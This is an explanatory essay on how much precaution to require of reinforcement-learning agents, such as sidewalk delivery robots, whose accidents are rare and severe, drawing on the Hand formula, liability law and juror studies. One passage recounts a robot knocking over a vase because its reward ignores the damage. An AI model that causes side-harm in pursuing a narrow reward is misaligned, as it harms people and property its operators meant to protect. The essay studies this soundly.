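# How much care to require of learning agents whose accidents are rare and costly

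## The problem, the terms and a worked example

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts over time toward actions that score well. Researchers and companies have applied the method to games, video recommendations, traffic and power grids, and increasingly to robots that work close to people. A robot that carries groceries along a sidewalk can knock somebody down. Its makers can nearly always make this less likely by capping its speed, making it wait longer at crossings, routing it around a dangerous junction or paying someone to watch its cameras. These precautions cost money or reduce the number of deliveries, so somebody has to decide how much care to require.

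Courts have long had to decide how much care to require in accident cases. A learning agent adds a difficulty because the evidence it learns from is lopsided. When accidents are rare and severe, the agent encounters the burden of taking care on every trip but almost never encounters the harm that care prevents.

### How the agent learns

At any moment the agent is in some situation, or *state*. For a delivery robot this is roughly its position, speed, battery charge and whatever its cameras pick up. The agent takes an *action* (drive on, slow down, wait), the situation changes, and it receives a *reward*, a number. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) note that the reward can be a simple measurement, such as how long someone watched a video, or a mix of several, such as a car's lane position and its fuel use. It can also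 stay at zero for a long stretch, until the agent completes a task. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*, and the purpose of training is to find a good one.

A good policy is one that earns a high *total return*, the sum of all the rewards that follow. Designers usually count later rewards for somewhat less, by multiplying each by a discount factor γ (gamma) once for every step of delay:

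total return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Chance makes a policy's total reward vary from run to run, so the usual practice is to rank policies by their average total. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this objective "risk-neutral". Under it, a policy that earns $10 for certain ranks equal to one that earns $20 or nothing on a coin toss.

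The quantity that matters most for what follows is the *action value*, or Q-value: the total return the agent can expect on average if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′).

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, V(s′) is the average return from there on, and the sum runs over all the situations that might come next. For a robot at a curb, "go now" and "wait ten seconds" each have an action value, and the difference between them is how much worse it is to wait, provided that the rewards measure everything that matters. An agent that knows the action value of every option can simply choose the option with the highest value, as the overview *Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

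The agent does not know these values at the start, so it has to estimate them. In the methods that *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as value-based, it begins with guesses and corrects them after each observed reward. Suppose the robot's estimate for a trip at full speed starts at $0, each trip pays $10, and the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result. The estimate is $1.00 after one trip, $1.90 after two, and about $9.95 after fifty. Each trip here stands alone; in longer tasks, the agent corrects toward the reward plus its estimate of later rewards. It must also try actions that do not currently look best, or it will never find out that some of them are better.

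Such experiments are harmless in a board game but can be dangerous on a street. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, observes that mistakes in real-world training could be catastrophic. Developers can instead train the agent in a simulator, which may misrepresent the world, or in the real setting with a person ready to take over, which fails when decisions come too fast for the person to follow.

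None of this makes an agent careful unless care raises its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but no one can list everything the robot might break. Likewise, if a delivery robot's reward is the trip fee minus running costs, breaking a pedestrian's hip doesn't lower it. A penalty for the injury helps, but agents also tend to mislearn events they almost never experience, which is a training problem.

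### Precaution, burden and expected harm

Amodei and colleagues use "accident" broadly, for unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Here the word has its everyday sense of an event in which the agent injures someone or damages something, whether the cause was bad design or bad luck.

A *precaution*, or *care*, is anything an agent does, or that someone imposes on it, that lowers the chance or severity of an accident but requires giving something up. What is given up is the precaution's *burden*. It includes money for equipment and wages, as well as useful work: a robot that waits longer at every crossing makes fewer deliveries in a day. Lawyers who write about AI use the word just as broadly. In *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of blame for harm by AI systems, the burden covers the cost and effort of content filters, human oversight and limits on what an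 agent may initiate.

*Expected harm* is the probability of an accident times the loss if it happens. A one-in-a-million chance of a $2 million loss on each trip is an expected harm of $2 per trip. The $2 is an average over a very large number of trips, not a loss anyone suffers on a single trip. American courts weigh the burden of a precaution against expected harm using the Hand formula, which requires the precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

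Care usually comes in degrees. A *care level* is one of several ordered degrees of precaution, each with its own cost and accident rate. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, built a small version of this into a learning problem. Their agent crosses a grid of squares with a cliff along one edge, and with each move it picks both a direction and an amount of carefulness, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, so a slip has a chance of 1/2 at c = 1, 1/4 at c = 2 and 1/8 at c = 3. The cost of a move rises by the same amount with each unit of c. Every extra unit therefore costs as much as the one before and removes half as much risk. With 14 levels on offer, the best policy was more careful on the squares nearer the cliff, and often moved away from it. (Their aim was to work backwards, from how careful an expert is to how bad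 the fall must be.)

### Who sets the level

The agent on the grid picks its own care level, but in the real world several parties influence it. The designer writes the reward and builds the brakes, and the operator decides where the machines run and who watches them. Legislators and regulators can impose a minimum, and a court can find afterwards that the care taken was not enough.

The delivery company Starship Technologies has met most of these within a few months. On 26 October 2026 one of its robots entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked hard and hit it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. According to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, the company blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals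 for cars and pedestrians lined up. It also rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Rerouting is a precaution the operator chose, and its burden is presumably a longer trip for every delivery that would have crossed there.

The Arizona legislature has set part of the required level of care. Companies that run delivery robots there must have a person who actively monitors the machine and can take physical control of it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, which reports on a lawsuit against Starship. The plaintiff, a parking attendant who was 73 at the time, alleges that a robot reversed into her on a university campus in September 2023 and left her with permanent injuries. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covered the suit in July. She is suing in both strict liability and negligence. Gilbert and colleagues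 explain that under strict liability, a producer is liable for the harm its system causes, whatever its designers intended. Under negligence, the designers are at fault only if they acted irresponsibly when they could have foreseen and prevented the harm. So a court that hears a negligence claim has to decide how much care was due, while a court that applies strict liability can leave that choice to the company and make it pay for the harm.

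A rule about care can also have different targets. It may apply to an agent's individual choices, such as a robot's failure to wait at a particular curb. Ashton points out that some laws of this kind don't require a bad outcome. In Britain, careless driving is an offense even if nobody is hurt, and causing death by careless driving is a separate offense. American law already has such a standard for human agents, who must act with the care, competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes this standard from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law on people who act for others.

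The rule may instead apply to the people responsible for the agent. The same Restatement makes a principal (the person or firm the agent acts for) liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent, and *Governing AI Agents* suggests a comparable rule for those who design and deploy AI agents. *Operational Agency* describes the risk-utility test in product law, under which a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

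Design matters more for an agent trained by reinforcement than for a human driver, because the robot's behavior at the curb follows from a policy that somebody trained earlier on a reward that somebody wrote. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the risks of such systems come mainly from how designers specify the task. Whether a rule targets individual choices or the design still makes a practical difference. A rule for individual choices can require more care outside a school at three in the afternoon than on an empty path at night, which a single setting for the whole fleet cannot do.

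### The delivery robot

The example from here on is a simplified robot that earns $10 a trip before costs. An accident costs $2 million. The robot can run at four levels of care. Level 1 might be a lower speed limit, and level 3 might add long waits and detours, but only the numbers matter to the example.

| Care level | Burden per trip | Earnings per trip after burden | Accidents per ten million trips | Expected harm per trip |
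|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10.00 | 10 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $9.50 | 4 | $0.80 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $9.20 | 2 | $0.40 |
| 3 | $1.40 | $8.60 | 1 | $0.20 |

The last column is the accident rate times $2 million. At level 0, ten accidents in ten million trips is a rate of one in a million, which gives $2.00 per trip. The figures are invented and the example is simplified. Every trip is alike, trips do not affect one another, and there is only one kind of accident, with a fixed cost, whereas real accidents range from a bruise to a death.

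The number of trips, at least, is realistic. Starship had completed eleven million deliveries over 24 million kilometers by the time of the Tallinn crash, a company executive said in Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026). A little earlier, Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* reported a fleet of more than 3,000 robots and more than ten million deliveries, or about 3,300 per robot.

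Now let the example robot make 100,000 trips at level 0, the work of about thirty real machines. The chance that it finishes without a single accident is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. In that likely case its records show $1,000,000 earned and no harm. At level 3 the same trips would have earned $860,000. The $140,000 difference is plain in the data. The expected harm at level 0, $200,000 over the whole run, appears nowhere in it, because the harm does not arrive at $2 a trip. It arrives as nothing at all or as $2 million at once.

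A clean record is also weak evidence of which level a robot is running at. The chance of 100,000 trips without an accident is 99% at level 3 and 90% at level 0. Someone who thought the two levels equally likely before seeing such a record should afterwards put about 48% on level 0 and 52% on level 3. After the Tallinn crash, an executive said that the company's robots had already passed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times. Even a robot that fails on average once in 10,000 passes has about a two in three chance of completing 4,000 without failing.

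More trips would settle the matter. Over ten million trips at level 0, the company would almost certainly have an accident, and it would learn its accident rate fairly well. But those trips would cause about ten accidents and $20 million in losses, and they could take years. Starship, founded in 2014, needed about twelve years to make that many deliveries.

So the care level has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own experience of accidents, and the work falls into five steps:

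1. Choose a decision rule, meaning a way to compare burden with expected harm, and settle whether very bad outcomes should count for more than their probability alone would give them.
2. Decide on whose behalf the agent runs risks. The company collects the $10, and the person on the sidewalk may never have agreed to anything.
3. Estimate the harm, both how likely an accident is at each level and how much it would cost.
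4. Estimate the cost of care from the agent's learned payoffs, where its experience is plentiful.
5. Train the agent to the chosen level, and check that it stays there.

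## Weighing the cost of care against expected harm

The usual reference point for comparing burden with harm is an American case about a barge. The barge broke away from its mooring, collided with another vessel and sank, and the owner of its cargo sued. The bargee, whose job was to mind the barge, had been away for a long time during working hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand put the answer in algebra. Let P be the probability that the barge breaks away, L the loss if it does, and B the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it left out the precaution although

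B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard.

Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, repeats a puzzle earlier commentators had noticed. Hand measured the burden by what staying aboard would have meant for the bargee (the barge, Hand wrote, must not be the bargee's prison). But the defendant was the owner, whose burden was presumably the cost of keeping the barge attended. The same mistake is easy to make with a robot. Waiting at a curb is no hardship for the robot, but the company bears a burden because it makes fewer deliveries.

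Courts in many American states have since used Hand's test, and courts in Australia, Canada, England, Ireland and Israel apply similar ones. But the test plays a smaller role in practice than its wide adoption suggests. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, points out that judges do not typically explain the formula to juries, and that Hand later warned that its factors are hard to estimate precisely. Some defendants, such as common carriers, also owe more care than the formula requires.

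### From one precaution to a level of care

Read literally, the formula compares the burden with the whole expected harm. That is right only if the precaution removes the whole risk, and few do. Perry gives the example of spending $50 on care to cut the chance of a $1,000 loss from 10% to 6%. The expected harm without it is $100, twice the burden, but the care prevents only $40 of that harm, so it isn't worth $50.

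Economists avoid the problem by treating care as a quantity to choose. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, takes the goal to be the lowest possible sum of the cost of care and the expected harm that remains. If x is the amount spent on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level, the task is to choose x to minimize

x + p(x)L.

Suppose each extra dollar of care makes an accident less likely, but by less than the dollar before it. The sum of spending on care and expected harm then falls as long as one more dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and rises after that. It is lowest where −p′(x)L = 1, when the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner had already argued along these lines with numerical examples. Shavell credits John Brown (1973) with the first clear proof that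 liability rules can lead self-interested people to this level of care.

When care comes in steps, the same reasoning gives the marginal test: keep moving up for as long as the next step costs less than the harm it prevents. For the delivery robot, burden and expected harm add up to $2.00 a trip at level 0, and the steps look like this:

| Step | Added burden per trip | Expected harm prevented per trip | Burden plus remaining harm after the step |
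|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $0.50 | $1.20 | $1.30 |
| 1 to 2 | $0.30 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| 2 to 3 | $0.60 | $0.20 | $1.60 |

The company should run the robot at level 2. Over ten million trips the third step would cost $6 million and prevent one accident, worth $2 million. (This counts expected harm at face value. A rule that gave bad outcomes extra weight could require more care.)

Comparing level 3 directly with level 0 gives a different answer. Moving from level 0 to level 3 costs $1.40 and prevents $1.80 of harm, so it passes the Hand formula, but only because the net savings from the first two steps outweigh the net loss from the third. Level 3 has a lower total cost of care and harm than level 0 ($1.60 against $2.00), but level 2 has a lower total than either.

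Courts may be prone to this mistake. According to the drafters of the Third Restatement of Torts, whom Perry cites, courts typically let the plaintiff name a precaution and then compare it with what the defendant actually did. The legal economists William Landes and Posner disagree, and think that courts reason at the margin. A plaintiff injured by a level 0 robot could name level 3 and win. That verdict would be right, because a company at level 0 is negligent on either comparison, but it would do harm if other companies read it as an order to run at level 3. The package comparison gives the wrong setting to a designer who has to choose one in advance.

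The step-by-step test can also stop too early when precautions make each other more effective. Pandya imagines a railroad whose trains set fire to crops, with expected damage of $100,000 a year. Spark arresters would cost $50,000 and prevent $40,000 of damage. A water tank would cost $15,000 and prevent $12,500. Neither is worth buying alone, but together they cost $65,000 and prevent $89,500. A delivery company could face the same problem if a remote operator can react in time only when the robot moves slowly. The operator might not be worth the wage if the robot runs at full speed, and slowing the robot might not be worth the lost deliveries without an operator.

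The safe procedure is therefore to add the burden and remaining harm for each available combination and pick the one with the lowest total. The shortcut works for the delivery robot because each step prevents less harm per dollar than the one before: $2.40, then $1.33, then $0.33.

### What belongs in the burden

The price of a precaution can be a small part of its burden. In another of Pandya's examples, a railroad could electrify its line for $35,000 a year, but this would drive away the enthusiasts who come to ride behind a coal-fired engine. They bring in $210,000 of profit, so the total burden is $245,000, far more than the $40,000 of fire damage that electrification would prevent. For a robot, the burden includes the value of the deliveries lost to the precaution, which takes separate work to estimate.

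Some precautions also protect the person who takes them. *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?* (Cooter and Porat, 2000) describes a driver, John, whose seat belt is broken. Slowing down from 30 to 25 miles an hour would cost him 100 in lost time and reduce expected harm by 150, of which 75 is to himself and 75 to others. The total reduction exceeds the cost, but a court that looks only at the risk to others would compare 100 with 75 and find that John may go on driving at 30. John has no reason of his own to slow down either, since the time is worth more to him than the 75 of expected harm to himself.

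Cooter and Porat correct this by using the *net burden*, which is the cost of care minus the reduction in the actor's own risk. John's net burden is 25, well below the 75 that slowing down saves others. The correction hardly matters for a delivery robot. If each accident also wrecked a $5,000 machine, the net burden of moving from level 2 to level 3 would be a twentieth of a cent lower. An accident would have to cost the company itself more than $4 million for that step to be worthwhile.

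The burden of a precaution should also include the harm it does to other people, which Perry argues courts have mostly ignored. In Perry's example, a bus driver could slow down at a personal cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm. Slowing down would also delay the passengers, who are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and cost patients about $480 in lost care. The usual test counts only the driver's $50, so it requires the driver to slow down. Including the patients' loss raises the burden to about $530, which is more than the harm avoided, so the bus should keep its speed.

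A New Hampshire court reasoned this way before *Carroll Towing*. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.*, a power cable fell on a telephone line in a storm, and the noise injured a woman who was on the phone. She argued that the power company should have hung wire baskets where the lines crossed. The court held that the company was not negligent, because the baskets might leave live cables dangling over the street, where they could electrocute people.

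Under level 2, robots waiting at crossings may block wheelchairs and strollers. Level 2 was ahead by only $0.10 a trip, so if the blocking costs other people more than that, level 1 becomes the better choice. Perry would count such costs if they are reasonably foreseeable. Even if the company had to pay for every accident, it would still choose level 2, because it would pay for the injuries but not for the blocked sidewalk.

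### How much activity

If a court sets the required care at level 2, a company that wants to save money will comply. At level 2 it pays $0.80 for care and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. At level 1 it would pay $0.50 for care and expect to pay $0.80 in damages, and at level 0 it would expect to pay $2.00 in damages. Strict liability leads to the same choice. Under that rule the company pays for every accident, so its costs are the totals in the table above, which are lowest at level 2.

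Negligence is harder for a court to apply, because the court must find out how much care the defendant took, and what each level of care costs and achieves. Some kinds of care are impossible to establish in court. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A robot keeps better records than a driver, but a court might still find it easier to check the speed limit than the many choices that went into training.

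A negligence rule also doesn't limit the number of trips. At level 2 there are still two accidents in every ten million trips, an expected harm of $0.40 a trip, and a careful company doesn't pay for it. The company will send out a robot whenever a trip brings in more than the $0.80 it spends on care. If the fee measures what the delivery is worth, the trip is worth making only when the fee exceeds $1.20, the cost of care plus expected harm. In Shavell's illustration, a person gains 40 from doing something once, 60 in total from doing it twice and 69 from doing it three times. Each time costs 3 in care and causes 10 in expected harm. The best number is two, because the third time adds only 9 in gain but 13 in care and expected harm. Under negligence the person does it three times, because they pay only the 3 for care.

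A court could in principle treat forgoing an activity as a precaution and apply the Hand formula to it, but courts rarely do. According to Shavell, this is because they would need to know how much the defendant engaged in the activity and what it was worth to them, which is practically impossible to find out for something like walking a dog. A delivery company's books would show its trips and fees, so courts could get this information more easily, but they are no less reluctant to apply the formula this way.

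This matters more when more danger remains after due care. Blasting stays dangerous however carefully a firm does it, and the law commonly applies strict liability to it. At $10 a delivery, few of the example robot's trips would fall between $0.80 and $1.20.

### Who bears the reasonable risks

In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil argues more broadly against leaving that remaining $0.40 with victims. Weil accepts efficiency as the goal but thinks the Hand formula fails to achieve it, because injurers who take every worthwhile precaution still don't bear their remaining risks. They therefore engage in too much risky activity and have too little reason to choose safer equipment.

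Large SUVs endanger pedestrians more than compact cars do, but a court will not call it negligent merely to own one. The formula requires more care where the possible injury is larger, but the extra care may not offset the extra danger. Weil works through a case in which the probability of injury falls slowly as spending on care rises. For a possible injury of about $341, the formula requires $100 of care and leaves other people with $241 of expected harm. For one of about $6,795, it requires $1,000 of care and leaves them with $2,049. Someone who switches from the safer machine to the more dangerous one therefore pays $900 more for care, while the expected harm to strangers rises by about $1,800. A delivery company choosing between a light robot and a heavy one could be tempted to choose the heavy one for the same reason. The effect depends on how the risk falls as spending on care rises.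 If each extra dollar cuts the risk by a constant percentage, the remaining expected harm is the same for both machines.

The distortion can even lead to too little activity. Weil reports an example by David Gilo and Ehud Guttel, in which a factory could end its pollution with a $120 smokestack. At low output, the factory earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so the formula does not require the smokestack. At high output, it would earn $1,100 and do $130 of harm, so the formula would require it. The factory keeps output low to avoid the expense, although the extra output would add $100 of profit and only $20 of harm.

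Weil's last complaint is that courts make mistakes. If a $900 precaution prevents $1,000 of expected harm, a self-interested company will take it only if it thinks a court is more than 90% likely to hold it liable otherwise. Courts are seldom that reliable. But the 90% threshold applies only when the precaution removes all the risk. If some risk remains, a company that takes due care also avoids liability for the accidents it could not prevent, which gives it another reason to comply. The delivery company would choose level 2 as long as it expected courts to catch a careless company more than 40% of the time. Courts can also hold a company liable when it was careful enough. Weil notes that small errors can therefore push companies above the best level of care, as they try to avoid being wrongly found careless.

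The standard objection to strict liability is weaker for robots on sidewalks. The objection is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to look out for themselves or stay away from danger. Shavell shows that no liability rule based on care can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. But hardly anybody will risk a broken hip because a company would pay for it, and walking down the street is not an activity the law should discourage.

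Weil's own solution is to keep the Hand formula for customers, because they have agreed to deal with the company and the price can reflect the risk. For strangers, Weil would divide the loss according to how far each side's conduct caused it, even if neither was careless. The delivery robot would stay at level 2 under this solution, but there would be changes in who pays the remaining $0.40, how many trips the company makes and perhaps how heavy its robots are.

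### Harm beyond the company's assets

So far we have assumed that the company can pay. Shavell assumes the same in the basic model, but treats inability to pay, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem, as an important exception.

Suppose the delivery company has assets of only $500,000. Under strict liability an accident costs it $500,000 instead of $2 million, so at level 0 it expects to pay $0.50 a trip. Moving to level 1 would cost $0.50 a trip and save it only $0.30, so it stays at level 0. It would move to level 1 if its assets exceeded about $833,000, and to level 2 only if they exceeded $1.5 million.

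Negligence gives a company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that reaches level 2 escapes liability altogether, even for the accidents that its care does not prevent. The company would take due care if it had more than $800,000 in assets. Below that figure, occasionally paying out everything it owns costs less than taking care.

Weil's forthcoming article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. Punitive damages are awarded on top of the victim's loss. They would be useless after a catastrophe, when the company already cannot pay, so they have to come from smaller accidents to affect its choices. If the $500,000 company causes a hundred minor accidents, at $2,000 each, for every severe one, it will never pay $1.5 million of the severe loss. If courts added $15,000 to the award in each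 minor case, the company would face the full cost of its conduct, in amounts it could pay as they fell due.

The court would have to know how many minor accidents occur for each severe one, which is hard to establish before a severe one has happened. The company might also respond by preventing only the minor accidents. For example, padding the robot's corners would reduce bruises but would not stop the robot from driving in front of a bus.

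### The objection to balancing

Legal theorists who follow Kant object to this comparison. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, summarizes their view that people are free and equal, and that nobody may use others as a means by exposing them to significant risks they have not accepted. On the strictest version, the burden of removing a significant risk is irrelevant. Softer versions count the burden but give it less weight than the harm.

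The judge Lord Reid came close to the strict version in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball just outside her home. He refused to consider how difficult it would have been to prevent the accident. If cricket creates a substantial risk at a particular ground, he wrote, "it should not be played there at all." He still ruled for the defendant, because the risk in this case was extremely small.

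In *Negligence*, Simons uses the story of the Ford Pinto to explain the appeal of such views. In the popular version, Ford calculated that stronger fuel tanks would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million. The tanks would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, which Ford valued at $49.5 million, so it did nothing. Simons calls the story mythical. Ford did not base that decision on these figures, and the value of $200,000 per death came from a government agency. The story may show only that this value was too low, though many people take it as proof that balancing is monstrous. At anything above about $690,000 per death, the same calculation would have required the stronger tanks.

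Another of Simons's examples is harder to resolve with more accurate estimates. Amy speeds to the hospital with a sick child. Beatrice speeds to a business meeting, and if she misses it, a delay to a health program may lead to several deaths. Most people would excuse Amy but not Beatrice, although Beatrice's trip may save more lives. Simons concludes that the burden of a precaution matters, but that a fair judgment must weigh other values as well as total benefit.

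Defenders of the formula also have a moral argument. Perry cites Gary Schwartz, who held that someone who won't spend $50 to spare others $100 of harm is treating their own interests as more important than other people's. Ernest Weinrib, a leading Kantian, once defended the formula on similar grounds but later withdrew that argument. Perry agrees with Weinrib's later view that the formula cannot rest on justice between two people, and defends it only as a way to reduce total costs.

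For a fleet of robots, the result of the strict Kantian view depends on whether risk is counted per trip or across all trips. The risk on a single trip at level 0 is one in a million. If that is too small to be significant, the company need not take even the first step, which costs fifty cents and prevents six accidents out of ten. Across ten million trips, an accident is almost certain at level 0, and the chance is still about 63% at level 3. If that is significant, no level of care is enough and the robots must stay off the streets. A softer rule avoids both results. In a later case, Lord Reid suggested that the burden does matter when a risk is real but small, because somebody who can easily remove such a risk should not impose it. That rule would probably require level 1. It's less clear whether it would require the next two steps, while the marginal test at least gives an answer.

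### What jurors respond to

In an American negligence case, the jury usually decides whether the defendant acted reasonably. Jaeger ran five online experiments with a total of 1,046 American adults to find out whether lay people's judgments follow the Hand formula. Each participant read one short case that stated the burden, the probability and the loss, then rated from one to eight how strongly they agreed that the defendant was negligent. Jaeger varied the figures so that the low burden was always below the expected harm and the high burden always above it. The ratings of someone who followed the formula would therefore depend only on the burden.

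| Experiment and case | Burden | Probability | Loss | What changed the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmer whose method may bury a neighbor's barn | $6 or $100,000 | 0.2% or 20% | $4,000 or $400,000 | Burden and probability |
| 2. Man who builds a cricket field without netting | $4 or $14,400 | 1% or 40% | $600 or $24,000 | All three |
| 3. The same field, built by a company | $4 or $14,400 | 1% or 40% | $600 or $24,000 | Probability |
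| 4. The farmer again | $90 or $9,000 | 0.6% or 60% | $22,500 or $10,000, tied to the probability | Burden and probability |
| 5. As in 4, with the calculation done for the reader | $90 or $9,000 | 0.6% or 60% | As in 4 | Burden and probability |

The burden mattered in four of the five experiments. In the first, the average rating was 5.9 when the safer method was cheap and 4.3 when it was expensive. The probability of loss also mattered, with an average rating of 5.6 when it was high and 4.7 when it was low. The hundredfold difference in the size of the loss had no effect. Some verdicts were far from the formula's. For example, 44% of participants found the farmer negligent for not spending $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn.

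Arithmetic mistakes don't explain this. In the fifth experiment, participants read which method a cost-benefit analysis favored, and a higher probability still raised the average from 5.1 to 6.1. Participants also seemed unaware of what had influenced them. In the first experiment, they reported that all three figures had influenced them about equally.

Jaeger takes the results as support for a partly Kantian account of how lay people think. The results fit that account, but Jaeger acknowledges that participants who compared nothing, and only felt that a $6 precaution is too cheap to skip, would have produced the same effect of burden. The probabilities in the study were also far higher than those of a delivery robot, and no participant judged a risk of one in a million.

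The third experiment is the most awkward for a company, because its defendant was a company and the burden had no detectable effect. This single result may be chance, but it suggests that a company that runs at level 2, because level 3 would cost three times the harm it prevents, cannot count on a jury to give that reason any weight. The weak effect of the loss could favor the company, since it suggests that jurors may underrate accidents that are rare and terrible. Hindsight works against the company, because every juror in an accident case knows that harm followed, and Simons notes that people who know this give a much higher estimate of how likely the harm was beforehand.

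### Standards for AI developers

Negligence law judges a decision as of the time it was made. Simons compares this to stopping a videotape at the moment of choice and asking what the person should have done, given what they could have known. For a human driver, that moment comes at the crossing. For a trained robot, it could come at the crossing or months earlier, when a designer set the reward and approved the policy. The designer may have been unable to foresee an error at one badly lit crossing, even though it was obvious that the robot might misread a signal somewhere. A court may therefore find nobody at fault if it asks whether that particular error was foreseeable, but find that the company should have tested more if it asks about misread signals in general.

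In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main legal basis for holding developers responsible. The article deals with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents, but much of the argument also applies to robots. One reason to prefer negligence to strict liability is that negligence can take account of benefits that developers provide but cannot charge for. Under strict liability, a developer who pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit might withhold a product whose total benefit exceeds its harm.

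Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Developers would owe compensation for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human does in committing a serious wrong. Courts would also adopt a malfunction doctrine. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ordinarily, a victim must name a precaution that the developer left out. This is hard for a pedestrian to do when the behavior came out of training, because even the developer may not know which change would have prevented it. A drawback of the malfunction doctrine is that the jury may never weigh the burden of a precaution against the expected harm.

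The Restatement of Agency requires human agents to take the care normal for agents in similar circumstances. This standard also doesn't weigh the cost of care against expected harm. It relies on custom, which jurors seem to find persuasive. In an earlier study of 210 people, Jaeger found that their judgments followed how many others would have taken a precaution, not whether it was worth its cost. A new kind of machine has little custom behind it, so the first companies to deploy it would largely be setting their own standard.

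Ramakrishnan also finds it disturbing that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating their systems. They are in the best position to discover what the systems may do, but the threat of lawsuits deters them from looking and from telling others what they find. A delivery company that measures its accident rate at each level of care gives a future plaintiff the value of P in the Hand formula, while one that never measures it can say that nobody knew. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change in the liability rules will solve this problem, and calls for regulation that lets public bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate and reduce the risks before an accident happens.

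## Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The marginal test, which puts the delivery robot at level 2, treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 million as exactly as bad as losing $2 for certain. Many people would treat the chance of disaster as worse, and some decision theorists think they are entitled to. If those theorists are right, level 2 may not require enough care.

### The case for and against averages

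The standard theory of rational choice works with *utility*, a number for how much someone values an outcome. An option's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest one. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give three bets that the theory ranks as equal, because each has an expected utility of 4.5:

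- Toss a coin. Heads wins 10 and tails loses 1.
- Toss a coin. Heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001.
- Draw one of a million balls. One ball wins 5,500,000 and every other ball loses 1.

Nearly everyone would care which of two risks they had to take, even if both had the same average cost. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, object that a system designed to minimize average cost ignores everything else about the costs, such as how bad the worst few percent are. Markovits makes a similar objection to the standard Hand formula in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, pointing out that a precaution usually changes the spread of possible losses as well as their average, and that the formula leaves out what this spread costs the people exposed to it.

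Expected utility does allow for one kind of caution, which comes from valuing each extra dollar less than the one before. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Buchak describes Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket. She prefers $50 for certain to a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, because a second $50 would do little for her. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he makes the same choice because he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility can explain Bob's choice only by assuming that he, like Alice, values the second $50 less.

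The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, no matter how rich they were. If the reason is that extra dollars are worth less and less to them, they must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount, however large.

Maurice Allais described two choices in which most people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options in the second choice include an 89% chance of $1 million. Without that shared part, the second choice is the same as the first, so no set of utilities produces both preferences. Buchak thinks these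 people care about features of the gamble as a whole, such as the least they could receive, and aren't confused.

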